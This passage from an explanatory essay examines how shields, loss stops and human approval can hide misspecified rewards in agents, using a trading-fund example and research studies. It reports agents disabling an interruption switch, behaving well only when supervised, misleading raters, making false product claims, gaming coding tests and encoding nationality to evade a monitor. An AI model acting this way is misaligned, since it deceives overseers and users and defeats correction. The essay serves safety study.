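where Z is the total probability that the policy gives to allowed actions. Suppose the fund's agent would wait 10 percent of the time, make an ordinary trade 30 percent of the time and push up the closing price 60 percent of the time. If the fund blocks the last of these, Z is 0.4. The agent then waits 25 percent of the time and makes an ordinary trade 75 percent of the time. An agent that never wanted to manipulate the price, and chose those percentages freely, would have exactly the same trading record.

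Langlois and Everitt tested four learning algorithms. Two were versions of Sarsa. Empirical Sarsa learns from the next action actually taken, while Virtual Sarsa learns from an action drawn from the agent's own policy. The others were Q-learning and an evolution strategy, which tries variations of a whole policy and favours those that get more reward.

They prove that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa learn the policy that would be best if nothing modified the agent's actions, provided that the agent keeps experiencing every action in every situation. Empirical Sarsa accounts for modifications to its future actions but not to its current one. The evolution strategy accounts for both, because it compares policies only by the total reward they earn.

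One test used a small grid from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), in which a supervisor may interrupt the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first presses a button that disables the interruption. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the button alone, while Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy learned to press it. *AI Safety Gridworlds* had attributed such differences to whether an algorithm learns about the policy it is following or about another one. Langlois and Everitt show that this distinction doesn't predict the result, since Virtual Sarsa learns about its own policy and still doesn't press the button.

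In another test, the agents' reward had a deliberate flaw that they could exploit, and a supervisor intervened when it detected the exploit. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa kept attempting the exploit and the supervisor kept stopping them, so they earned little reward. The other two algorithms adapted to the supervision and earned more. In general, an agent that adapts to supervision can behave well where somebody checks it and badly elsewhere.

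Langlois and Everitt conclude that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa are arguably preferable despite earning less reward, because they "make the reward misspecification obvious to the overseer". This is a good argument for anyone worried about masking, since an agent that repeatedly runs into a block draws attention to the reward error, while one that has learned to avoid the block may look as if it has no error.

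But the argument works only if the overseer can see the attempts, which requires a log of blocked actions. Many systems would not give such clear evidence, because a block that never fails can prevent the agent from learning the exploit, leaving no attempts to log. The proofs also cover only algorithms that store a separate estimate for every action in every situation, whereas most modern agents use neural networks.

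Ignoring modifications can also be harmful. In another grid, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions became random. Agents trained with Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank the whisky because they ignored its effect on their later actions, just as they had ignored the off switch. A robot that learned this way might not avoid damaging its own motors. Engineers can avoid this problem by treating damage as part of the environment and the operator's interventions as changes to the agent's actions, but they have to know in advance which events are damage and which are interventions.

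### Four Snake players with and without a shield

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) measured how much good behaviour depends on a shield, using a two-player version of the computer game Snake. Each player steers a snake along corridors and wins by eating all its apples first or by cutting off the other snake so that it crashes.

Before each junction, the shield calculated the probability of a collision on each route the agent could take and blocked routes that were too dangerous. The agent gained 10 points for an apple and 100 for a win, and lost 100 for a defeat and 50 for a tie. These rewards encouraged the agent to get close to the other snake and try to cut it off, which made the shield especially useful.

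They trained four agents with deep Q-learning, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network. One had no shield, and another had a strict shield, which blocked any route with more than a 1 percent risk. The other two had shields with risk limits of 1 percent and 50 percent that also deducted 100 points for each blocked route. Each agent then played 1,000 games with a strict shield and 1,000 without any shield.

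| Training | Wins with shield on | Wins with shield off |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 913 | 870 |
| Strict shield | 906 | 698 |
| Strict shield with penalties | 919 | 776 |
| Permissive shield with penalties | 925 | 741 |

The best and worst agents were only 19 wins apart with the shield on, a difference that could easily be luck, but 172 wins apart with it off. The 94-win gap between the agent trained without a shield and the best of the others is far too large to be luck in the games, although another training run might have produced somewhat different agents.

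This comes close to measuring masking directly, because the same four agents played with and without the shield and nothing else changed. Someone who saw only the shielded games would have thought the agents equally good. If forced to choose, they would have picked the one with 925 wins, which won only 741 games without the shield.

However, the shield hid a missing safety habit rather than a wrong reward. The reward already discouraged crashes because it penalised losing. But a shield blocks many of the moves that would have led to this penalty, and Könighofer and colleagues explain that an agent that has not been penalised for an unsafe action can mistake it for a safe alternative.

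A wrong reward could reverse the ranking of the agents. If crashing had earned points, the agent trained without a shield could have discovered this in training, and would probably have behaved worst once the shield was off. Agents trained behind a perfect shield would never have experienced the exploit. Byrd's trading agents showed the same pattern, since only the one with access to the extra order types learned to spoof.

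Penalties for blocked routes only partly closed the gap. Könighofer and colleagues suggest this is because the shield looks several steps ahead. The agent may lose points for entering a corridor where a crash could happen much later, so it doesn't learn which move would cause the crash. Penalties worked better for a more cautious agent that concentrated on eating apples. Training it with penalties and a strict shield considerably reduced its crashes when it later played without a shield.

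Training with a shield can still be better. In an earlier experiment with a much simpler agent, Könighofer and colleagues kept the shield on during testing. The agent trained with the shield won 96 of 100 games, compared with 54 for the one trained without it. They advise keeping the shield on after training, which is reasonable as long as nobody takes the shielded results as evidence about the agent itself.

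### Withdrawing a shield gradually

Agents sometimes keep their good behaviour after a shield is removed. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) tested agents on six grid tasks, such as crossing a maze of traps or avoiding patrolling robots. The agents could see only part of their surroundings. Some trained with a shield for the first 1,000 attempts and then continued without it. For others, the shield became gradually less likely to intervene until it was inactive.

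The table gives the number of safety violations, averaged over the six tasks. Training lasted 5,000 attempts, and each attempt could include at most one violation.

| Shield | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| On throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Withdrawn gradually | 27 | 5 |

Withdrawing the shield gradually preserved nearly all of the safe behaviour. Removing it suddenly worked much less well, although these agents still had about half as many violations after learning as agents that had never had a shield.

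These results don't contradict the Snake experiment, because Carr and colleagues let their agents keep learning after the shield was removed, whereas the Snake agents had to play with whatever they had learned while shielded. Gradual withdrawal works because the agent occasionally takes an unsafe action and experiences the result, while the shield still blocks most other unsafe actions. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) similarly recommends a shield that is strongest early in training and weakens as the agent's own policy becomes safe.

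The shield also gave the agents a better start. In one task, an agent acting at random reached its goal about 1 percent of the time without a shield and about 8 percent of the time with one. An agent that has already found the goal can lose that reward by taking risks. This advantage may be smaller in games like Snake, where agents earn points more regularly.

But all of this depends on a reward that discourages unsafe actions. In four of the six tasks, the agent lost between 10 and 1,000 points for a violation. In a fifth task, a crash ended the attempt before the agent could earn anything. Gradual withdrawal let the agents discover these consequences.

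With a wrong reward, the same procedure would teach the agent the exploit. If the fund lifted its block on the last-minute purchase 1 percent of the time, the agent would eventually make the purchase, receive a reward of 3 instead of 1, and start proposing it regularly. Könighofer and colleagues point out that an agent can learn a safe policy only if its reward captures all the relevant safety constraints. An engineer therefore needs to check the reward for the blocked actions before phasing out a shield.

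### A loss stop that fires too late

Shields act on a forecast, but most trading stops act on losses that have already occurred. Such a stop can fail to give any warning of a bad strategy. Suppose the fund's agent discovers a strategy that gains 1 percent in 98 percent of months and loses 60 percent in the rest. Its average monthly result is

$$0.98\times 1\%-0.02\times 60\%=-0.22\%$$

The strategy therefore loses money on average. But if the months are independent, the chance of a year without a loss is 0.98^12, or about 78 percent, and the fund would gain nearly 13 percent in such a year. The chance of no loss is 48 percent over three years and 30 percent over five.

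The fund also has an automatic stop that closes all positions and halts the agent when losses reach 5 percent. The stop does not fire in a good month. If the price falls 60 percent in a single jump during a bad month, the fund has no chance to sell at a 5 percent loss, and the stop fires when 40 percent of the fund's money is left.

The stop is still useful because it halts the agent before it eventually suffers another loss of the same size. Over ten years, a fund that never stopped would have two or three such months on average, and two would leave it with 16 percent of its money before counting any gains. The stop would also work well against a slow loss. At 3 percent a day, a 60 percent loss takes about 30 trading days, and the stop would fire on the second day, with the fund down about 6 percent.

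If a stop responds only to losses, the fact that it has never fired adds no evidence to a profitable record with no losses. That record is itself only weak evidence that the agent's strategy is reliable. Suppose a manager initially thinks the agent is equally likely to have found this strategy or one that reliably gains 1 percent every month. A year without a loss raises the probability of the reliable strategy only from 50 to 56 percent, and three years raise it to 67 percent.

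An agent with an accurate reward and enough data would learn to avoid the losing strategy, but the reward could easily be wrong. Programmers often limit the size of rewards so that a few extreme values don't disrupt training. If they scored each month by its return in percentage points but limited the score to between −1 and 1, the 60 percent loss would count as −1 instead of −60. The strategy would then score 0.96 a month on average, close to the maximum, even though it loses money.

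The stop itself could introduce an error. Suppose the fund trains its agent in a simulator that includes the stop and assumes that it always sells at exactly a 5 percent loss. The strategy's average monthly result in the simulator is

$$0.98\times 1\%-0.02\times 5\%=0.88\%$$

The agent would learn that the strategy is very profitable, because in the simulator the stop removes most of the loss. It would also have a reason to prefer investments that collapse suddenly over those that decline slowly, if the former paid slightly more in good months. In the simulator, both would lose at most 5 percent, but in a real market the stop would protect the fund only against slow declines.

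An accurate simulator wouldn't necessarily solve the problem if it relied on historical data. Ten years of monthly results would have about a 9 percent chance of containing no 60 percent loss. An agent trained on such a history would have no evidence against the strategy, and neither would anyone who tested the agent on the same data.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

A stop can also come too late because it depends on people. On 1 August 2012, the US brokerage Knight Capital lost over $460 million after its order-routing system sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes. The cause was a software fault, not a misspecified reward. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. Incoming orders activated old code on that server, which kept buying and selling without tracking whether the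 orders had already been filled.

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted trades accumulated, but exceeding the limit did not automatically block further orders. The firm ended up with about $3.5 billion in unwanted purchases and $3.15 billion in unwanted short sales. Its main risk-monitoring tool relied on people to notice a problem and did not display the limits, so the people watching it had to know them already.

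Before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 automated emails that identified an error, but the SEC found that nobody acted on them that day. Staff then tried to fix the fault while the system was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated the old code there as well. Knight had automatic shutdowns triggered by losses, but only for certain strategies in one of its trading groups.

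## Human approval of an agent's actions

At Knight Capital, the system kept trading until somebody noticed the fault and stopped it. An approval requirement instead prevents an agent from acting until a person agrees. That person can use judgment, whereas a position limit or a shield only applies a written rule. A reviewer who can see enough may catch the effects of a wrong reward, but the wrong reward itself may still go unnoticed, depending on what people do with the refusals.

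### One order from proposal to refusal

Suppose the fund lifts its position limit and has a trader approve every order instead. Two minutes before the close, the agent proposes to buy 20,000 shares. The trader's screen shows the order's size, its price limit and a one-line explanation from the agent, such as "price expected to rise".

The trader can check that the order's size isn't absurd, that its price is close to the market price and that the fund has the cash. But an ordinary investment and an attempt to push up the closing price can produce exactly the same order. To tell them apart, the trader would need to know how far a purchase of this size usually moves the price and how many shares the fund already holds, since pushing up the close is profitable only with a large holding.

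Many coding agents, which are language models that write software and run commands on a user's computer, ask permission before each command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that these prompts show the command but not its effect on the user's files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains.

If the trader refuses the order, the fund has to decide what the agent does next. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one method, used in a version of its coding agent where a second model approves or refuses actions. After a refusal, the system sends the agent the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without working around the block. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in total, the system stops the agent and asks a person. This is sensible when a harmless alternative exists.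 But an agent that has learned to push up the closing price could respond to a refusal by proposing ten smaller orders, and each new attempt is another chance to get approval.

### Filter, training signal or evidence

The simplest use of approval is to filter the agent's actions at deployment. Like an automatic block, this filter hides a reward error unless somebody records what it stops. If the agent proposes to push up the closing price on 60 days out of 100 and the trader refuses on 57 of them, the trading record contains only three odd purchases, which could pass for coincidence.

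Besides keeping the refusals, someone has to find out why the agent makes these proposals. The fund might instead ban large orders after 3.55 p.m., which would improve the filter but leave the reward unchanged. Anthropic collected 52 actions that its employees had refused or that somebody had flagged later, and used them to test the approving model. That is a good use of refusals, but it too improves the filter without explaining why the agent proposed those actions.

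Approval can also be a training signal, with the agent gaining reward for each approval and losing it for each refusal. This can correct a wrong reward, but it can also replace it with another wrong one, which rewards whatever this trader approves based on this screen. Suppose there are ten equally profitable ways to push up the closing price and the trader recognises nine. If an agent uses all ten equally often, the trader will refuse nine out of ten attempts. If the agent then trains on profit from approved orders, it will learn to use only the tenth way. Refusals will fall to zero, while successful manipulation will become ten times as common.

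The refusal log would look the same if the agent had stopped manipulating the price. Training on approvals therefore makes them less useful as evidence about the reward, which is their third use. A refusal is most informative when the refused action would have scored well, because the proxy then conflicts with human judgment about a specific action. An approval is weaker evidence because the action may only look good. To learn the most from refusals, the fund can score the refused orders in a simulator and investigate the high-scoring ones before training on any of them.

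### Models that learned to win approval

Much of the evidence about approval as a training signal comes from language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model then trains to get high predicted ratings. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this makes answers more correct or only more convincing. The models answered questions about long stories and wrote short programs. Human evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer and ten minutes to judge a program.

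Training raised human approval by 6 to 14 percentage points across three set-ups but barely changed correctness. In one of the story set-ups, evaluators accepted 41 percent of wrong answers before training and 65 percent afterwards. The trained models invented supporting evidence or picked it selectively. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the simple tests evaluators tended to try.

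Later work casts serious doubt on this demonstration. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it had cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 percent of the questions were impossible to answer. The model that predicted the ratings was never given the story. When they fixed these faults and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent and the reward hacking disappeared. It also disappeared when they kept the newer model but reintroduced the missing-text fault, although that model learned very little. They tested only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the experiments with human evaluators.

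The original figures are therefore a poor guide to ordinary training. They better describe an extreme case, in which the agent can't find the right answer and the rating can't depend on it, so the agent can only learn to persuade the rater. A trader who sees an order but not the fund's holdings is in a milder version of the rater's position. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in production systems trained on user feedback.

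Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a case closer to user feedback in *Machine Bullshit*. A language model acted as a shopping assistant to customers who could see only the products' prices. The researchers controlled what the model knew about whether the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted. They compared the model's claims before and after training for immediate customer satisfaction.

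| What the model knew about the feature | Claimed the product had it, before training | Claimed the product had it, after training |
|---|---|---|
| Product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The researchers also estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. Those beliefs changed much less than its claims did, so the training had mostly weakened the link between the two. The first row shows how masking could occur, because an auditor who checked only products that had the feature would have concluded that training made the assistant more accurate. The models were small, and another language model classified their claims, but the increases are far too large to be noise.

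### Approving a step before its results are known

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to train on approval that removes one kind of reward hacking even if the approver can't recognise it. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the later rewards it leads to as well as the immediate one. MONA drops the later rewards and adds a score from the approver instead, so the agent picks the action a in situation s that maximises

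$$r^{I}(s,a)+r^{A}(s,a)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the approver's estimate of how much the action will help later. The approver must make this estimate without seeing what the action led to. The agent can still follow long plans, but only if each step looks useful to the approver.

Suppose buying a large block of shares at midday costs the fund's agent 0.1 in fees. Pushing up the closing price then scores 3 if the agent has the block and −0.5 if it doesn't. Ignoring the discount, an ordinary agent gets 2.9 if it buys the block and pushes up the price, and 0 if it does neither, so it buys. Under MONA, the midday purchase is worth −0.1 plus the approval score. If the trader sees no particular merit in the purchase and gives it 0, the agent doesn't buy, even though nobody has worked out what the block was for.

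However, if the fund already has a large block for a good reason, pushing up the close scores 3 in a single step. MONA doesn't prevent this, so the trader still has to recognise the manipulation. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit, giving the example of a program that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers. They say MONA can't fix a chatbot's habit of flattering users either. The agent also still has an incentive to sway the approver about the current step.

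The researchers tested the method on three tasks. In one, a language model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to approve the loan from the rewritten version alone. They constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

With ordinary training, the model satisfied the monitor but still scored higher than is possible without using nationality. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. Its summary for a Welsh teacher praised her "very low debt-to-income ratio", but when the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, the summary warned that she had very little disposable income. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as is possible without using nationality, and changing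 the nationality made little difference to its results.

In the second task, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very easy tests, which its bad programs could pass. The MONA model got a lower training reward but did better on held-out tests. In the third task, an agent in a small grid earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole, and a camera ended the task when it detected this. The agent became more likely to block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole as the researchers lengthened its optimisation horizon.

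All three results support the argument that an agent has no incentive to set up a future exploit if it gets no credit for future rewards. They provide little evidence about human approvers, because a language model or a formula supplied the approval in every task. Both language-model tasks also had only two steps.

Another test shows why approval must not depend on results. The researchers had a fixed model complete each loan decision and used the outcome as the approval score for the agent's summary. The agent learned to slant its summaries so that the fixed model would respond to nationality, and the exploit returned. A trader who scored each order after seeing the day's profit would also bring back much of the original reward.

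An agent trained with MONA can't learn good plans that the approver doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which DeepMind's program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Experts first took it for a blunder and later thought it brilliant, so an approver would probably have scored it badly. Because Go has a perfect reward, discouraging such a move has no benefit. A trading reward is imperfect, so a plan that scores well but makes no sense to the approver may be either a discovery or an exploit. In early 2025, the researchers advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, which they thought were too weak to justify this drawback.

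### How carefully people review

Both the filter and the training signal depend on people carefully checking what they approve. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, accept 93 percent of permission prompts and that people stop paying close attention over time. The acceptance rate alone doesn't prove that attention declines, because a perfect reviewer would also accept 93 percent if exactly 7 percent of requests were bad.

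Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and that this rose to over 40 percent by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when needed.

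That interpretation is reasonable, and working this way may even be a better use of people's attention. But oversight then depends on someone noticing a problem while the agent is working. Users most often interrupted to supply missing context or corrections (32 percent) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 percent). An exploit that looks like quick, competent work would give them neither reason to interrupt. Human involvement was also lower for more complex work on Anthropic's developer platform, at 67 percent of actions compared with 87 percent for the simplest tasks.

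Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Of those who closely reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61 percent still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems did this more often than those who didn't. In the file-damage study, problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported incidents. In 80 of those 105, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt hadn't given the user enough information. Because the data include only cases in which something went wrong, they can't show how often review works.

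*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) gives a rough estimate of how often an agent's overreach is caught. In its experiment, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved every action individually, another set rules in advance to allow, forbid or ask about each type of action, and a third relied on a model to review the actions.

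The group with rules did worst. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved most of what the agent asked about. They approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group. Yan's figures imply that the people who reviewed every action individually let through about 40 percent of the excessive ones, even though they had only 18 decisions to make. Some of them may have been happy with the extra actions, so some approvals may not have been mistakes.

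Automation bias is excessive reliance on a machine's output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) reports that people sceptical of AI were more accurate overall when checking its suggestions, although they also "corrected" more answers that were already right. The quality of the first three sets of suggestions made no difference to how people treated the next seven, so early mistakes didn't make them more careful.

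*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found this bias and four that didn't. All four tested experts on tasks that suited their work. Many of the other nine used online workers, who could earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the result. A trader with money at risk might therefore do considerably better than the people in most of these experiments.

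### A trader who clicked through 711 warnings

Expertise did not prevent an error at Citigroup's London trading business on 2 May 2022, when a trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares created an order for $444 billion. The error caused the Nordic share crash that later prompted ESMA's review. It was a typing mistake and involved no learning agent, but regulators documented in unusual detail how human confirmation failed.

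According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value. The system displayed a pop-up with 711 warnings, only the first 18 of which were visible without scrolling. Most were soft warnings, and the trader overrode all of these with one click. Hard blocks, which nobody on the desk could override, stopped $248 billion of the order. A second pop-up showed the remaining total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

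The *Final Notice* (2024) from the PRA, the UK's banking supervisor, concludes that traders could easily click through the pop-ups. Carelessness contributed to the error, but so did the information on the screen. The trader had checked one field for the order's value, but a data feed was down, so the system multiplied the 58 million units by a default price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million and took this as confirmation. The warning about the total value was far down the list and showed only that the system couldn't calculate it.

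The people monitoring the trades did not catch the mistake either. One team failed to escalate 284 alerts, and another team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. The trader found the mistake about 11 minutes after the first pop-up, by looking at a separate risk display. The display showed a negative exposure of $800 million that was growing fast, when it should have shown a positive exposure of about $1.1 billion. By the time the trader cancelled the order, Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and it lost $48 million.

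The check that worked used a number that didn't come from the faulty entry screen. The case is also evidence against relying on judgment where a simple rule is available. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard limit on the total value of such orders since 2013, and the FCA found that the same limit in London would have stopped the whole order.

### Twenty bad actions and one reviewer

Even a good reviewer will miss something if there are enough bad actions. If a reviewer catches each one with probability 0.9, and the misses are independent, the chance of catching all 20 is

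$$0.9^{20}\approx 0.12$$

On average, two of the 20 get through. A second reviewer with the same catch rate would raise the chance of catching all 20 to $0.99^{20}$, or about 82 percent, if that reviewer's misses were also independent of the first reviewer's.

The first reviewer is a poor filter because it lets some bad orders through, but its refusals are still useful evidence. The reviewer refuses about 18 orders, and the chance of it refusing none is negligible. If the fund reads its refusal log, it will know that something is wrong with the agent.

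Misses are unlikely to be independent when they share a cause. Suppose that on nine days out of ten the bad actions look suspicious and the reviewer catches all 20, but on the tenth day they look normal, so the reviewer approves them all and the refusal log is empty. The average catch rate is still 90 percent, and the chance of catching all 20 on a given day is 90 percent, up from 12 percent if misses were independent. A second reviewer with the same screen and training would also approve the bad actions on the tenth day.

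Training on approval makes this worse, because it rewards bad actions that look normal. After training, reviewers could catch a much smaller share of bad actions than the fund measured beforehand, as in the example with ten ways to push up the closing price. Separate reviewers help only if they would make different mistakes, perhaps because one sees the order and another sees the change in the fund's total holdings.

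### What reviewers can do that rules can't

The best argument for human approval is that people recognise unacceptable actions that nobody thought to forbid. The building managers who worked with the learned cooling controllers could do this, and so can users of coding agents. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked an agent to cancel a job, and the agent tried to delete the one with the most similar name. A general rule against deleting jobs would have been wrong, but the user knew which job was theirs.

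Automated reviewers still miss some of these cases. Anthropic's approving model let through 17 percent of the 52 real actions in its test set. In most of the misses the company examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. Anthropic says the system shouldn't replace careful human review where the stakes are high. The comparison between the model and people somewhat favours people, because the test set contains only actions that somebody had noticed.

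So the argument holds when review is careful. The evidence suggests that careful review requires enough time to do more than glance at a request, and a clear view of the action's effects, such as which files will change or how much of the closing volume an order represents. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) wanted to know whether an action matched their request, whether they could undo it and whether they could later work out what had happened. How closely they watched an agent depended partly on how much time they had and how tired they were.

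Reviewers also need information that doesn't come from the agent. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations from a request before its approving model sees it, so that the agent can't persuade the model to make a bad decision. When Anthropic left in both the explanations and the output of the agent's tools, the approving model did worse on the test set. People may find such material harder to ignore. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that human judges are difficult to help when they can see the output of a system that is usually right.

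Finally, reviewers need to have few decisions to make, even apart from doubts about whether people can keep reviewing every action as agents do more. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8 percent of agents' actions on its developer platform are irreversible. If a person reviewed only those, an agent that took 1,000 actions a day would need about eight approvals a day. But this would miss most spoofing orders, which are reversible because the agent can cancel them.

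The fund could instead ask its trader to approve one plan for each day. The trader would have far more time for each decision, but an exploit would be harder to spot in a whole day's plan than in a single order. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step between approvals as large as the approver can still evaluate accurately. For the fund, that might be a group of related orders, shown with the resulting position and their expected effect on the closing price.

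## What happens when restrictions loosen or fail

A fund that finds order-by-order approval too slow may let its trader approve a day's orders together, or may raise the agent's limits and stop requiring approval. A factory may take down a fence after its robot has worked safely behind it for a year. Each of these changes gives an agent with a wrong reward more ways to act on the error. Restrictions also fail by accident, sometimes while the people in charge still believe the restrictions are working.

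### Nine wrong rewards and larger networks

Pan and colleagues ran the founding experiment on how extra freedom affects an agent with a misspecified reward. They define an agent's optimisation power as the range of policies it can effectively search, which depends on its actions, observations, training time and neural network size. Either a tight limit on actions or a small network can therefore put an exploit out of the agent's reach.

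Pan and colleagues trained agents in four simulations. In one, the agent controlled some of the cars on a busy road. In another, it tightened or relaxed social-distancing rules each day during an epidemic, in a population modelled on Austin, Texas. A third agent gave insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes, and a fourth played the Atari game Riverraid. For each of nine wrong rewards, the researchers trained agents with networks of different sizes, the largest between 100 and 10,000 times as big as the smallest, and then scored them on the true reward.

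| Simulation | Error in the proxy | True reward as networks grew |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No harm |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Fell abruptly |
| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of journey time | Fell abruptly |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near a merge | Fell abruptly |
| Epidemic | Gives health too little weight | No harm |
| Epidemic | Ignores political cost | Fell abruptly |
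| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No harm |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | No harm |
| Insulin | Uses health risk instead of cost | Fell gradually |

The clearest failure came from rewarding average speed. The agent controlled a car that had to join a highway from a side road. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger ones kept the car stopped before the merge so that highway traffic never had to slow down.

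A made-up example shows why staying put scores well. Suppose 20 cars are travelling at 30 metres a second and another car is waiting to merge. If it merges, all 21 cars travel at 28 metres a second. If it stays put, the average speed is 20 × 30 / 21, or about 28.6, even though one car isn't moving. But over a 600-metre stretch, staying put makes the average journey time worse once the waiting car takes more than 50 seconds. A reward based only on speed does not penalise the longer average journey time.

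Two of the other failures are more debatable. In the epidemic simulation, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because strict rules with few visible infections could cause unrest, but many health officials would welcome the result. In the insulin simulation, larger networks reduced the patient's risk but gave more insulin. At $0.32 a unit and $1,350 for an emergency visit, the extra insulin cost more than the visits it prevented. This is a failure only for a patient who cares about cost above all, as the true reward chosen by Pan and colleagues assumes. The three traffic failures are much better evidence that a larger network can make a tolerable proxy harmful.

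Some misspecified rewards stay harmless as agents become more capable. In one Riverraid experiment, agents earned a proxy reward for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, although the true reward was the game's score. Agents with larger networks flew better and passed more checkpoints, which also earn points, so the true reward rose with the proxy. Some agents did find a bug that held the plane still at the start of a level, where it could survive without shooting. Greater ability is dangerous only if it improves the exploit more than the intended behaviour.

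Whether a misspecified reward appears harmless also depends on what researchers vary. The Riverraid reward that gave smooth movement too little weight did no harm when Pan and colleagues used larger networks. But when they trained an agent on it for longer, the true reward rose and then fell.

### Finer control of a car's acceleration

Pan and colleagues also tested a direct restriction on the agent's actions, which network size is not. They rounded the acceleration that a traffic agent chose to the nearest multiple of a fixed step. If the car can accelerate or brake at up to 3 metres per second squared, for example, a step of 1 gives the agent seven options and a step of 0.1 gives it 61.

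As the steps became finer, with the network size unchanged, the proxy reward stayed roughly level and the true reward fell. An operator who watched only the proxy would have missed the decline. Better information had a similar but weaker effect. When the epidemic agent got more test results, its proxy reward hardly changed and its true reward dropped slightly.

These tests each used a single simulation, so they can't show how often finer control does harm. But Byrd's trading agent spoofed only when it had extra order types, which makes it a second case where a wider action space made the same reward harmful.

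### Later tests with language models

Pan and colleagues expected reward hacking to become more pronounced as models grew. Language models that write code give a more mixed picture.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could run a set of visible tests, each of which checked one feature. Hidden tests then checked whether the features worked together, as the written specification required. *SpecBench* measures reward hacking as the difference between the two pass rates. Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests, and the difference was smaller for stronger models but never reached zero.

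This seems to contradict the traffic result, but the tasks differ. A small network could already merge a car properly, so extra ability mainly helped with the exploit. But weak coding models can't build an operating system, so extra ability also helps with the real job. The measure also favours strong models, because a program can fail the hidden tests through incompetence as well as hacking. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised test inputs, which is clearly hacking, but an agent that tried to connect its features and failed would also widen the gap.

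*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against inferring a general effect of size from the hacking rates of different models, because their training, prompts and tasks also differ. It considers a comparison within one model family more suggestive. On a test of tool use, DeepSeek-V3 exploited the scoring in 0.6 percent of cases, and a version with additional reinforcement learning did so in 13.9 percent. This result and the four before-and-after comparisons by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues suggest that training against imperfect scores affects hacking more than general ability does.

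The lasting effects of such training are especially important when a restriction loosens. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained coding models on incomplete tests with three known loopholes. In their main experiment, the pass rate on these tests rose to 86 percent, while the pass rate on a complete set of tests peaked at 49 percent and then fell to 12 percent.

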